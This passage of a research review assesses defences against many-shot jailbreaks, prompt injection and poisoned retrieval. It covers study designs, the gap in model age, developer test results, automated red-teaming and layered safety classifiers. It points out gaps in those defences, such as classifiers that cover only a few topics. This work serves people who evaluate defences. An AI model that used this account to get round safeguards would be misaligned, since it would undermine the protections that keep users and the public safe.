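| Test | Did the attacker plan for the defence? | Prompts longer than in training? | Check on ordinary use | Measure of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues, fine-tuning | no | yes | harmless demonstrations | NLL |
| Anil and colleagues, warning | no | no training involved | none | replies |
| Ackerman and Panickssery, fine-tuning | partly | no | refusals, learning from examples, conversation | NLL and replies |
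| Sheshadri and colleagues, latent adversarial training | only in attacks by hand | yes | general knowledge, refusals | replies |
| Peng and colleagues, classifier | no | yes | false alarms | successful attacks |

None of the five gave an attacker full knowledge of the defence and a large budget to defeat it.

### The models in the tests and the models in use

Much of the evidence on many-shot attacks comes from Claude 2.0 and other models from 2023. The more encouraging fine-tuning result comes from one 8-billion-parameter model released in 2024. Sheshadri and colleagues also used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters for their main defence results. The largest open model in the ICLShield tests had 66 billion parameters.

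By comparison, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and Anthropic (2026) lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a release from the same month. Claude Opus 5, the subject of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dates from July. Developers seldom publish the sizes of their commercial models, so age is easier to compare. Claude 2.0 is more than three years older than the September releases, and Llama 3.1 is about two years older.

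The gap is smaller for retrieval and agents. Zhurekbay and colleagues tested RobustRAG on GPT-5.2, Park and colleagues studied poisoned procedures with Claude Opus 4.6, and Wu and colleagues included DeepSeek-V4-Pro in their tests of malicious skills. Operators can rely more on these figures than on the many-shot figures.

The old percentages could be too high or too low for newer models. A newer model may learn more from each harmful demonstration, but it has probably also had more safety training, and the developer may run classifiers alongside it. Some of the weaknesses should persist even if the percentages change. For example, perplexity filters can't detect wrong labels.

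### What developers disclosed in 2025 and 2026

Public results on many-shot attacks against the newest models are hard to find. The robustness section of the Astra system card gives no separate figure for these attacks, or for any others that work through demonstrations. OpenAI may have tested some without labelling them, but a reader can't tell how well the model resists such attacks.

The card reports tests that meet several of the requirements above. In one, OpenAI used a fixed set of jailbreaks written by automated attackers, half of them from an attacker that had supplied no training data. Another test used attackers that could respond to the model over several turns, and counted the defence as successful only if the model stayed safe in every allowed attempt. These attackers were also new to the model and differed considerably from those used in training. OpenAI ran both tests without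 the classifiers that protect the public service, so the results apply to the model alone.

Astra did better than earlier models on both tests, but the fixed set of prompts probably exaggerates the improvement. OpenAI says it had the attackers write those prompts to defeat past GPT models, so the past models were bound to do badly on them. The same caution may apply to OpenAI's separate announcement that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The multi-turn test is better evidence of progress because its attackers could adjust to whichever model they faced.

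OpenAI also trained Astra against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that learns to find prompt injections. GPT-Red and the models it attacks are trained together, so each must adapt as the other improves. This avoids the main weakness of training on a fixed collection of attacks, although Wallace and colleagues still consider robustness far from solved. In training, GPT-Red could alter only one tool response or a set of ordinary files in each task, so its attacks are more like planting a single poisoned document than filling a prompt with 200 harmful exchanges.

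On OpenAI's own tests of instructions hidden in outside content, the defence's success rate per query rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. If each query had an independent 0.21% chance of failure, an attacker would have about a 47% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 queries. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses, ran a separate evaluation with 1,810 selected attacks. With safeguards on, the estimated chance of an attacker succeeding at least once in 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

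These are substantial improvements, but the attacks involved commands to do something harmful, such as stealing data. As with StruQ, the results may not carry over to wrongly labelled examples, which contain no command.

Few academic teams could match the scale of OpenAI's search for new jailbreaks. One part used an estimated 200,000 hours on A100-class chips just to run the model under attack, or about 23 years on a single chip. OpenAI's testers could also read the model's private reasoning and the rules its safeguards apply, which outside attackers can't. They found new jailbreaks that produced help with software exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. The company thinks some jailbreaks of this general kind probably exist for any deep learning model, and aims to make them expensive to find.

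Developers also use classifiers outside the model. Astra's conversations pass through a fast classifier that detects biological, chemical or cybersecurity topics. It sends anything relevant to a second model, which checks whether the response is dangerous and can block it. In higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors the model's internal activations and can pause a reply for a further check.

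This arrangement has an advantage against many-shot attacks, because a classifier that checks the response can block a dangerous answer without detecting the demonstrations that led to it. But it covers only a few subjects, and isn't designed to stop a model from insulting a user or mislabelling a film review.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that an earlier version of Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of requests in real traffic. At that rate, a service with a million requests a day would refuse 3,800 of them. The newer version is meant to use less computation, lower the refusal rate and resist more attacks.
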